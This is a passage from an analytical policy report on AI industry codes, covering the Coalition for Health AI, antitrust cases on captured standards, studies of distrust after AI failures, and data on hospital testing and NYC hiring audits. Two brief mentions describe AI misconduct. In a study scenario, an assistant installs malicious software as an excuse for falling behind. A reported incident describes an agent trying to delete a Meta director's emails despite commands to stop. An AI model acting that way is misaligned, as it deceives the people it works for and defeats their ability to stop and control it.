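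Hospitals and vendors each tend to assign the work of monitoring AI to the other. The American Hospital Association (2025) urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to develop standards for how device vendors and developers evaluate AI after hospitals start using it. MedTech Dive reported that other hospitals and medical groups also told the FDA that monitoring was the manufacturers' job, partly because many hospitals lack the resources. Device makers' associations said that existing controls were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

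Software companies have their own associations. BSA represents large business software firms, and ACT represents small app developers, although Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding. The table compares BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* and ACT | The App Association's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* with the hospital guidance and the positions of hospitals' and doctors' associations.

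| | Hospitals' and doctors' associations | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Vendors' associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Many hospitals lack the resources | The hospital asks how the vendor tested the tool, then tests it locally | Developers test for bias and safety problems |
| Monitoring | Mainly the manufacturer's job | The hospital's job, with help from the vendor if the contract provides it | Deployers oversee use and review outputs; users report errors |
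| Disclosure | Developers disclose intended use, limits and training data before a sale | The hospital "should request" information | Developers give deployers enough information to judge quality |
| Liability | Developers accept it when an autonomous system fails | Not covered | Responsibility goes to whoever can reduce the risk |

The entries on disclosure and liability in the first column come from the American Medical Association, which represents doctors. Doctors have an interest in its position on liability because patients may otherwise sue them.

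Vendors' associations accept some duties. ACT, for example, wants developers to test their products, document problems and tell deployers which patients a tool suits. But it also wants requirements on small businesses to depend on "demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that might exempt a start-up's untested diagnostic tool until it had hurt someone.

The guidance is weaker on letting anyone check what vendors say. In 2024 ITI, a trade association for large technology companies, published an AI accountability framework that included "auditability". Burgan summarizes this as a company keeping records of its risk assessments, which is useful but doesn't give customers the right to see them. In 2023 BSA told the US government that AI auditing was too immature for compulsory outside audits, which was a fair description at the time but also suited BSA's members.

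The hospital guidance has a similar gap. The audit right that the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest covers how vendors use patient data, but not how well the model works. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask whether the vendor is "willing" to test the tool on a sample of patients like the hospital's own, but the vendor can refuse.

The guidance recommends collecting information from vendors on a standard form called a model card, and gives CHAI's own version as an example. The vendors and hospitals in CHAI negotiated what its card should contain. Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, writes in a slide deck that vendors share as much as possible "without compromising IP" (intellectual property). A hospital might learn from the card that a vendor trained its tool on 200,000 adults, but not how many of them were over 80.

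CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Gizmodo that "the ultimate liable party when a model is used is not the vendor" but the doctor and the health system, which gives hospitals a good reason to want more. His claim is too sweeping because patients can sue companies over defective products, though software contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay.

None of this shows who wrote which clause. The texts also serve different purposes, because an association lobbying a regulator will ask for more than it expects to get. To detect a vendor's influence, someone would need to compare successive drafts and see which requirements disappeared after vendors commented on them.

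### The Coalition for Health AI and its laboratories

Anderson helped start CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. CHAI became a separate nonprofit in March 2024. The Coalition for Health AI (2024) named 24 founding partners. Twenty were nonprofits, mostly large hospital systems, and the others were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CVS Health, which owns pharmacies and a health insurer.

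Critics soon accused big technology companies of controlling it. Michael Pencina, a board member from Duke, replied in July 2024 that they had only one of the board's seven votes, Fierce Healthcare reported. He was right about the number; the vote belonged to Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. But the other voting members included a Johns Hopkins professor who had founded an AI company, Bayesian Health, and a vice president of a venture capital firm, so three of the seven had professional ties to companies or investors that could profit from AI.

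CHAI's main project was a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test AI tools before hospitals used them. Its leaders proposed the network in a medical journal in late 2023. Anderson spoke of about 30 labs, spread across the country to test tools on different kinds of patients. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* says that member institutions such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford would host the labs.

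Under the plan, a start-up might have had to hand its product to a potential competitor for testing, because big academic hospitals also develop AI. In May 2024 Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican member of Congress, said that such labs did not "pass the smell test". Two federal health officials left their non-voting seats on CHAI's board that July. One cited possible conflicts with his new government role, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

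The Biden administration kept promoting the idea, but the details were missing. Fierce Healthcare reported that about 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024 to discuss who would pay for the tests and how labs would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

The project collapsed in early 2025. By Anderson's account, CHAI had expected hospitals to want tests before they bought a tool, but they were more worried about monitoring the tools they already had. One rich hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025, and that month Anderson was still telling members that the labs were "not dead". He has since called the idea a misstep.

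In place of the labs, CHAI began recommending partner companies, most of which sell software for managing AI. One partner, BeeKeeperAI, came closer to the original plan by using data from two medical schools to test heart failure models from different vendors. Each hospital remained responsible for testing most other tools. That suited vendors that disliked outside tests, but no evidence has emerged that they ended the project.

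### The cartel charge

On 1 October 2025 Politico reported that the Trump administration did not support CHAI, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, then attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate and stifle start-ups, and called the arrangement "a virtual and unethical syndicate". On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned on X of a "regulatory cartel".

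CHAI never had regulatory authority, as O'Neill himself stressed to Politico, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. In competition law, a cartel is a group of rivals that agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, and the officials' article gave no example of CHAI doing any of these.

O'Neill's argument about pressure to join was better. He said people in the industry had told him that start-ups felt they needed to be members, and he argued that no company should have to submit its work to competitors. Hospitals could create that pressure without any law by preferring products from CHAI's members. But the testing network he objected to had collapsed months earlier. CHAI had been so vague about this that Becker's Hospital Review still reported that October that CHAI had established two labs.

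In a letter to members, Anderson wrote that CHAI had "no regulatory mission or role" and offered to meet O'Neill's office. He told Gizmodo that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were start-ups, which joined to learn what hospitals wanted to buy. He said that each company had only one seat in a working group and that start-ups outnumbered big technology firms. However, founding partners also had a guaranteed seat on an advisory board that reported to the board of directors.

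The critics had interests of their own. The administration wanted companies to develop and sell health AI faster, with fewer approvals. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had accused big companies of using safety to seize the market. The firm invests in start-ups that would have had to pay for the tests. Its founders endorsed Trump in 2024 and backed a $100 million effort to influence AI policy. The reporter who wrote Fierce Healthcare's account of the labs took a job at a healthcare AI company while working on the story, though that company was not a source.

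O'Neill and Makary asked why the government would leave regulation to "the companies that profit from it". It's a good question, but it applies equally to a start-up that tests its own product and tells hospitals the results were fine.

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack, and Horvitz left the board. Anderson said no hospitals or other healthcare providers had left. CHAI now presents itself more as a voice for healthcare providers, and an unnamed executive told Fierce Healthcare that the row had pushed it to concentrate on its members. In February 2026, CHAI told its partner companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

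CHAI has regained some influence since then, mainly through its part in the Joint Commission's hospital certification. In July 2026 it began helping public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that by December Anderson was arguing that the biggest obstacle for health AI was a lack of proof that the tools work. The labs were supposed to provide some of that proof.

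### Two companies that captured a standard

Older technical standards provide clearer cases of abuse, because lawsuits exposed what happened inside the committees. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a boiler safety code, adopted by most US states, that required a device to cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but in 1971 a small rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that had a time delay.

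A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also the vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who answered it with the vice-chairman's help. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law, even though its leaders hadn't approved the scheme and the society gained nothing from it.

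The company didn't need to change the code, because it controlled the interpretation. Something similar could happen with an AI code. If a hospital asks whether a tool that updates itself every week meets the code, and the person who answers works for a vendor whose tool never updates, the answer could be worth millions to that vendor.

*Allied Tube*, decided in 1988, concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980, the association's members were due to vote on whether the code should allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel pipes for this purpose, recruited 155 people, including sales agents and an executive's wife, to join and vote against the proposal. Together with other steel companies, it packed the meeting with about 230 new voters, at a cost of more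 than $100,000. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules, but the Supreme Court still refused to treat their campaign as lobbying exempt from competition law. It said companies could try to persuade a standards body with evidence, but not by packing it with people who had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. A vendor can therefore probably argue openly for a weak disclosure clause in an AI code without breaking competition law.

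### Evidence from medical guidelines

Abuses that reach the Supreme Court are unusual, so they don't show how often ordinary financial ties affect guidance. Medical researchers have studied this more systematically. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) pooled studies that compared documents by authors with and without financial ties to drug and device companies.

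The researchers combined four studies covering 86 clinical guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had ties to a company were 1.26 times as likely to recommend its product. If 50 of every 100 guidelines without such ties recommended a drug, about 63 of every 100 with them would do so. But the margin of error ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be zero. When the researchers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and review articles, the estimate stayed the same and the margin of error narrowed to between 1.09 and 1.44, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

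Even this doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may prefer to fund doctors who already like its drug. Unlike drug guidelines, AI guidance also rarely recommends a particular product. Vendors have more to gain from how it divides up the work, and I know of no study that has measured their influence on that.

### Why not leave vendors out?

A code written without vendors could easily include the wrong requirements. For example, hospitals might reasonably want 90 days' notice before a vendor changes a model. But under that rule, a vendor that found a fault that made the tool miss strokes would have to wait three months to fix it. A vendor would spot the problem with this rule at once and could suggest an exception for urgent repairs.

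Vendors are also right that they and their customers know different things. BSA points out that a developer generally can't see how a customer uses its product. If a hospital buys a tool for adults and a doctor uses it on a child, the vendor may never find out. Vendors would miss this kind of mistake if rules made them do all the monitoring, and hospitals would miss flaws in the training data if it were all left to them.

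Vendors can give evidence and comment on drafts without having a vote, while hospitals, clinicians and patients decide what the code says.

### Which safeguards would help?

Voting limits would have stopped Allied Tube, which relied on the number of votes it had, but they do less about separate companies that share an interest. If a working group has 20 seats and 12 different vendors hold one each, no company dominates but vendors still have a majority. According to Orr-Ewing's slides, 75% of CHAI's 5,000 members call themselves "industry", and CHAI has a little over 200 health systems. "Industry" may include insurers and other companies that use AI, so the slides don't show how many members sell it. A limit on vendors as a group, like the Forest Stewardship Council's equally weighted chambers, would be stronger than a limit on each company.

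Limits on votes also don't affect who runs the meetings. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that the chairs of groups writing clinical guidelines have no conflicts of interest, and that people with conflicts be a minority of members. CHAI's first generative AI group would not have met the requirement for chairs. This rule would be simple to adopt, although in a new field it may be hard to find experts who have never worked for a vendor.

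Disclosing who pays is easy and worth doing, but people are poor judges of their own bias. In a 2002 survey of 100 clinical guideline authors by Choudhry, Stelfox and Detsky, 87% had some tie to the drug industry. Only 7% thought their own ties had influenced the recommendations, while 19% thought their co-authors' ties had. Disclosure also needs to cover amounts and terms. A hospital that knows a software company is CHAI's partner still can't tell whether CHAI earns more when the hospital buys that company's product.

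Public drafts let outsiders object before a code is final. The Coalition for Health AI published a draft of its framework for comment in June 2024. But vendors have more staff to write comments than patients do, so a consultation can add to vendors' influence if nobody sees what it changed. An association could publish every comment, the drafts from before and after the consultation, and its reason for removing each requirement. It should also publish its answers to questions about what the code means, since Hydrolevel's competitor did its damage through such an answer.

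## Do firms that use AI share a reputation worth protecting?

Firms that use AI seem to share a reputation only loosely. People who read about one AI failure tend to expect others, but much of their distrust is of AI in general, and an association of hospitals or insurers can do little about that. Such an association has a strong reason to enforce a code only if one member's failure hurts the others, and so far there is little evidence that it does. A code may do more good as a set of instructions, because many deployers don't know what to check.

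### What people conclude from one failure

In 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate how much home care its disabled residents should get. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave 205 people a news article about her case, which said that either an algorithm or a person had done the calculation. They then rated how likely the algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

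The pattern held across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, and even people with a background in technology showed it. Longoni and colleagues think this is because people see algorithms as much more alike than humans. The gap disappeared when they told participants that the states' algorithms had little in common and that different contractors had trained them. In four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalise more from AI errors than from human ones. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

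The study by Longoni and colleagues most relevant to associations added a third version, in which a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated another brand's chance of failing at 4.21, compared with 5.14 for another algorithm. This suggests that rivals suffer less if the public blames a company than if it blames the company's algorithm. But most participants assumed that people had made the brand's mistake, so the study can't show what happens to rivals when everyone knows a company's AI was at fault.

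In these experiments the second algorithm did much the same job as the first, so participants might have distrusted only benefits algorithms. Other work suggests that distrust spreads further. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 684 people read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Readers thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when it was human. An earlier study by the same researchers, which asked only about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group, found no such difference. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes another experiment in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

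Distrust of AI in general gives an association only a weak motive to regulate its members. Suppose careful testing costs a hospital $100 and creates $1,000 worth of trust in AI. If only the 50 members of the hospital's association share that benefit, they gain as a group when everyone tests. If 5,000 organisations in many sectors share it equally, the 50 members together get $10. They would then lose money even if the association could make every member test.

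### The firm, the vendor or the victim

When an AI fails, people put some of the blame on the firm that used it. *When chatbots cause trouble* found that customers were more likely to avoid a brand after a chatbot's failure if the chatbot was less human-like. According to a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, people tend to blame the AI first, but they blame a company more if it has exaggerated what its AI can do.

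A deployer may be able to pass some blame to its vendor. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the human user as less of a cause of the harm when the story also included the AI's developer. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. About 36% put part of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide it among the victim, the user and the company that provided the system.

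One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim. Part of this is arithmetic, because the remaining shares still have to add up to 100%. After allowing for that, the figure was 27%. A law firm or hospital that uses another company's AI would often be in the user's position, so it can't count on the vendor taking all the blame.

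Neither study included rivals among those who could be blamed, and the law generally doesn't hold them responsible either. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 Colorado law that covers some discrimination cases involving automated decisions and divides fault among developers and deployers according to each one's share. An employer therefore has a reason to check its own hiring tool but no legal reason to worry about a competitor's.

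### Do other firms' shares fall?

Share prices are a more direct test of whether one firm's failure costs others money. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) studied AI incidents at five US financial firms. The firms' own shares fell an average of 21% relative to their normal movement, while the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. By comparison, a chemical accident in the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care lowered the shares of other companies in the same line of business by about 1.1% over five days.

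Even 0.13% could matter to an association, since it comes to $2.6 billion in an industry worth $2 trillion. But share prices often move by more than 0.13% in an hour, and five firms are too few to separate such a small effect from chance. The 21% figure may also not be typical, because one firm with other serious problems could account for much of it.

Investors seem able to tell firms apart on AI risk. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, companies with low ratings for environmental, social and governance practices did 4 percentage points worse than companies with high ratings, mostly because of differences on social issues such as data privacy and security. Investors might distinguish less between firms after a scandal than they did after this product release. They also seem to respond differently to different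 AI risks. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which draws on 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles, found consistent effects on share returns for only one category of AI risk, misinformation.

A firm may even profit from a rival's failure. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) discusses how bad news about the chip maker Intel might raise the share price of its competitor AMD. An insurer has little reason to help prevent a competitor's scandal if it expects to gain that competitor's customers.

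### What other firms did after a scandal

In 2023 *Sports Illustrated* faced a public backlash for publishing AI-generated articles under fake author profiles. Wang and Laufer (2025) write in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI* that other media companies that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, then came under scrutiny. They describe a similar case in China, where journalists began checking other charities' appeals after a charity in Chengdu presented AI-generated images as pictures of real beneficiaries. These cases show that suspicion can spread within a sector, but Wang and Laufer didn't measure how much harm it did.

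They advise the other firms to keep their distance. A publisher, for example, might explain that it discloses its use of AI and that human editors check every article. This is much easier than getting a whole industry to follow a code, and the experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggest it could work. Participants expected no more mistakes from a person who made the final decision with an algorithm's help than from a person working alone. They had no way of knowing whether the person using the algorithm would check anything, so a firm might get the same benefit from a reviewer who approves everything.

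In 2023 families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that they said had denied care approved by doctors. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports the families' claim that the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case is ongoing, and it is unclear whether rival insurers or their association changed anything because of it.

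Lawyers' mistakes with AI led their professional body to respond. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published ethics guidance that tells lawyers to understand the AI tools they use and check the output. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, still lists at least four incidents from 2025 in which courts punished lawyers over apparent AI errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US firm, reportedly filed an emergency motion containing such errors. Nobody knows how many such errors lawyers would have made without the guidance.

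Fake citations in court filings are unusually easy to catch because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look them up. Few people who deal with a deployer's AI have someone with a similar motive to check its output for them.

### How deployers differ from older industries

| | Chemicals | Forestry | Clothing | AI deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the harm? | Explosions, yes; slow emissions, no | Cleared land, yes; damage to wildlife, less so | Fires and collapses, yes; overtime and harassment, rarely | Rarely; even the person harmed may not know |
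| Are there public data on results? | Yearly emissions for each larger US plant | Satellite images of tree cover | Few, apart from factory repairs in Bangladesh | Lists of reported incidents, but no error rates |
| How concentrated is the sector? | About 180 companies made most US output | Some very large companies, many small landowners | Large brands, thousands of factories | Varies, but often many small organisations |
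| Do firms control the source of the risk? | Yes, they run the plants | On their own land, but not where they buy wood | Indirectly, through their orders | They choose and use the tool but rarely build it |

Deployers do worse than chemical companies on all four points. Doing worse on the first two weakens a code most, because outsiders can't punish a sector for harm they never discover. If fewer than 1% of patients appeal against an insurer's decisions, nobody reviews the decisions about the other patients. A rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used AI.

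Incident lists don't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm linked to AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Its editor, Atherton, warns that clusters in the data partly reflect what staff chose to research. The database has many entries from Kosovo, for instance, because Atherton went looking for them. Only 5 of the 148 incidents were mainly about employment, pricing or profiling, but that doesn't mean such harms are rare. The database also can't show how many decisions an AI tool got right, so an association can't use it to rank its members.

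In a sector of thousands of clinics or recruitment agencies, no firm is big enough to gain from paying to improve the sector's reputation. But AI suppliers can be more concentrated than the firms that use AI, which may give firms with the same supplier a different kind of shared reputation. Longoni and colleagues give the example of Best Buy, an electronics chain that hired a company called The Retail Equation to decide which customers could return goods. Its algorithm wrongly banned many of them, and the class action that followed also named other companies that had automated their refund policies. Similarly, if 300 hospitals use the same faulty alarm, a patient who hears about the fault at one is right to worry about the others. These hospitals have a good reason to act together, but they may belong to several associations or none.

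Robotaxi companies are more like the chemical industry. Crashes are visible, there are few operators, and many of them develop their own driving systems. Wang and Laufer say that after a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian, people became more distrustful of self-driving cars in general. An association of robotaxi companies would therefore have a stronger motive to police its members than an association of employers that use AI to sort job applications.

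### Deployers that don't know what to check

Many deployers may not know how to follow a code, and penalizing them won't give them that knowledge. AI Singapore's *AI Governance Roundtable #5* describes a November 2024 discussion about companies outside the technology sector among people from industry, regulators and universities. One participant said that small and medium-sized firms "simply lack the confidence and the tools" to judge whether AI is right for them. Such firms make up 99% of firms in Southeast Asia.

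Participants also thought that vague and expensive requirements lead small firms to comply superficially or do nothing. They wanted guidance with specific steps for particular uses of AI. The meeting was small and lasted two hours, so it can't show how common the problem is. US hospital associations have made a similar complaint about resources, although they were also trying to get manufacturers to do the monitoring.

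Suppose a hospital tests an AI tool on 1,000 past scans that show a disease. The tool misses 45 of the 900 patients under 75 (5%) and 25 of the 100 older patients (25%). The overall miss rate is 7%, which might look acceptable to a hospital that didn't split the results by age. A line in an industry code could prompt the hospital to check.

Instruction probably helps most where the deployer already wants the right result. A hospital doesn't want to miss disease in its older patients, but an employer whose hiring tool rejects good older applicants may lose very little, so it could ignore the same instruction. The weakest organisations may also gain least. In Boudreau's experiment in Bangladesh, badly managed factories didn't improve even when buyers enforced the rules.

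Some small firms may want a code mainly for protection. One participant in Singapore said that they need to be able to show, if something goes wrong, that they followed the available guidelines. An owner who can't afford a lawyer could reasonably want that protection, but a careless firm would want it too.

Besides publishing instructions, an association could keep a shared collection of successful and failed AI projects, as the participants suggested. The failures would be especially useful, but firms are unlikely to publish their own, so an association could collect them without naming anyone. It could also pay for a test that each member would struggle to design alone.

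### Models change faster than codes

Detailed instructions soon go out of date, but associations are revising AI rules faster than older industries revised theirs. The chemical industry took 17 years to add compulsory outside certification to Responsible Care, while the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) went from guidance to playbooks and a certificate in nine months.

Vendors can still update their tools faster than associations revise their codes. If a vendor updates a tool every three months and an association revises its code every two years, the tool goes through eight updates between revisions. If each update has a 10% chance of making a particular check useless, the check has a 43% chance of still being useful after all eight.

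Many rules also assume that AI gives advice and a person decides, but AI agents carry out tasks themselves. In a February 2026 incident on Atherton's list, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta despite commands to stop. CREST's principle that staff should be able to intervene is sensible, but a security firm would need much more detail to make sure that an agent stops.

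General rules last longer than detailed ones. "Test the tool on your own patients after every update" should still make sense in five years, but a small clinic may not know how to run the test. An association could keep the rule in its code and put the method in a separate guide that it updates every few months. Somebody would have to pay for the updates, and a clinic that earned its certificate with last year's guide would need a reason to read the new one.

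## What has been measured among AI deployers, and how could a code's effect be shown?

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of an association code on organisations that use AI. The US hospital certification only began in June 2026, so researchers have had little time to study it. They have measured related things, such as how many hospitals test their AI tools and how many employers appear to follow a New York City law on hiring algorithms. These figures show how easily people could credit a code with changes that would have happened anyway. An association could avoid this by collecting data before members join and choosing at random who joins first.

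### The first certificates

Early certificates are better evidence of which organizations apply than of how certification affects them. Hackensack Meridian Health, which earned the first one, had already been refining its AI governance for years. If its 18 hospitals share one set of AI policies, a researcher would also have to treat them more like one case than 18.

*Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) is an account of going through a review by URAC, the other health accreditor. Such accounts can help researchers decide what to measure, but they tend to come from applicants that passed.

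It would be more useful for accreditors to publish how many requirements each applicant failed at first and how many of those it then fixed. If 30 hospitals failed an average of six requirements and fixed five of them before getting the certificate, the review probably prompted some of those fixes. These figures would miss any fixes that hospitals made before the review, and they wouldn't show whether the fixes lasted.

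### Hospitals were already testing more of their AI

The best figures on deployers' behavior come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the survey to study hospitals with predictive AI, such as sepsis alarms. The table shows how many of these hospitals had checked all or most of their models.

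| Type of check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after the hospital starts using the model | Not asked | 58% |

The share checking for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year, before the Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance in September 2025. If the share rises by another 13 points afterwards, the guidance may have added nothing. Hospitals were also setting up AI governance before the guidance came out. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* reports that nearly 70% of hospital finance chiefs said in 2025 that their organisation had some governance structure for AI, up from 40% in 2024.

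These are self-reports, and only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 technology survey. Among those with predictive AI, 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for bias. In another survey, 92% of respondents said their organisations tested outside companies' AI tools before using them, but only 44% had a dedicated place to do it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers*. The wording of a question also matters, because respondents may count anything from a short trial to a study of several hundred patients as a test.

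Researchers using the same survey can get different figures. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, also analysed the 2024 answers but included slightly more hospitals. They put the share checking most or all models at 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias, four or five points below the figures in the table. A code's real effect could easily be smaller than this difference.

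Everson and colleagues also found that hospitals tended to do all of these checks or none. About 47% did all three for most or all of their predictive models, while 33% did none of them for that many. A code would probably achieve more by getting some of that 33% to start than by certifying hospitals that already do all three.

### What happened with New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has banned employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. This is a law, not an association code, but a code might include similar process rules, and outsiders can look for the audit summaries online.

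Researchers who looked for employers' audits have found few. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants.

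Neither study gives a compliance rate, because the law doesn't cover every tool and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs is covered. An employer that hasn't posted an audit might be breaking the law, or it might not be using a covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An association could avoid the problem, because it knows who its members are and could require each one to list the tools it uses.

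The city also did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. An association that checks its own members could miss just as much and so publish a compliance rate that is too high.

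The city has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an enforcement agency with a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. If many more employers post bias audits in 2027 under the same law, the most likely reason is that they expect their compliance to be checked.

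A published audit can still be misleading. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening tool. The women's pass rate is 80% of the men's, which just meets a common US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. But if another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all, the true figure would be 67%. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide results below 80%. The city's law doesn't require employers to reach 80%, so they can publish a lower result and still comply.

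### Pledges by developers and a code for programmers

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used public information to score 16 AI developers on these commitments, which companies began making in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

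A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it hadn't described its security publicly. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because the study didn't compare them with companies that hadn't signed. The same method would work for deployers' codes and would be an easy way to find members that publish nothing. But it measures only the compliance that outsiders can see, so a company could raise its score just by publishing more.

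In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, when answering. This instruction had no observed effect on the answers.

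The experiment is good evidence that simply showing people a code has little effect. It is weaker evidence about association codes for deployers, because the participants answered hypothetical questions and faced no inspection or penalty. The code also dealt mainly with general principles. A nurse may do nothing new after reading "avoid harm", but would have a specific task if the hospital required a second check of every AI alert.

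### Which promises did the code add?

An association can start by checking which of the actions its members promised were new. Researchers did this for England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the government launched in 2011. Food companies, alcohol companies and other organisations signed voluntary pledges, such as putting health information on drinks labels, and reported their progress each year.

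In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2015), Knai, Petticrew and colleagues examined the plans and progress reports for the alcohol pledges. They judged whether each action could have resulted from the deal or would have happened anyway. About 65% of the actions appeared to be already done or under way when the organisation joined. Only 11% looked like a clear result of joining.

The progress reports were a poor guide to what had changed. Most described activities and gave few figures, and about 14% of the 2014 reports were identical to the previous year's. An association that counted the reports would have learned that most signatories were taking part, but little about what they had changed.

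The same sorting would work for a hospital AI code. Suppose a certified hospital follows 20 of the code's practices. Dated committee minutes, contracts and budgets show that 13 were in place before it decided to apply for certification. Another five were new, but the hospital might have adopted them anyway because a regulator was asking for something similar. The remaining two have a clear link to the code, such as a budget request that cites it. The code then accounts for between two and seven of the practices.

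This method is cheap and doesn't need a comparison group, but the sorting depends on judgement. A hospital might have dropped some of its 13 older practices if the code hadn't required them, so even the upper limit of seven could be too low. The method also can't show whether the new practices helped patients. It is most useful for ruling out claims of large effects, since a code can't have greatly changed a hospital that was already doing nearly everything it required.

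### Comparing members with non-members

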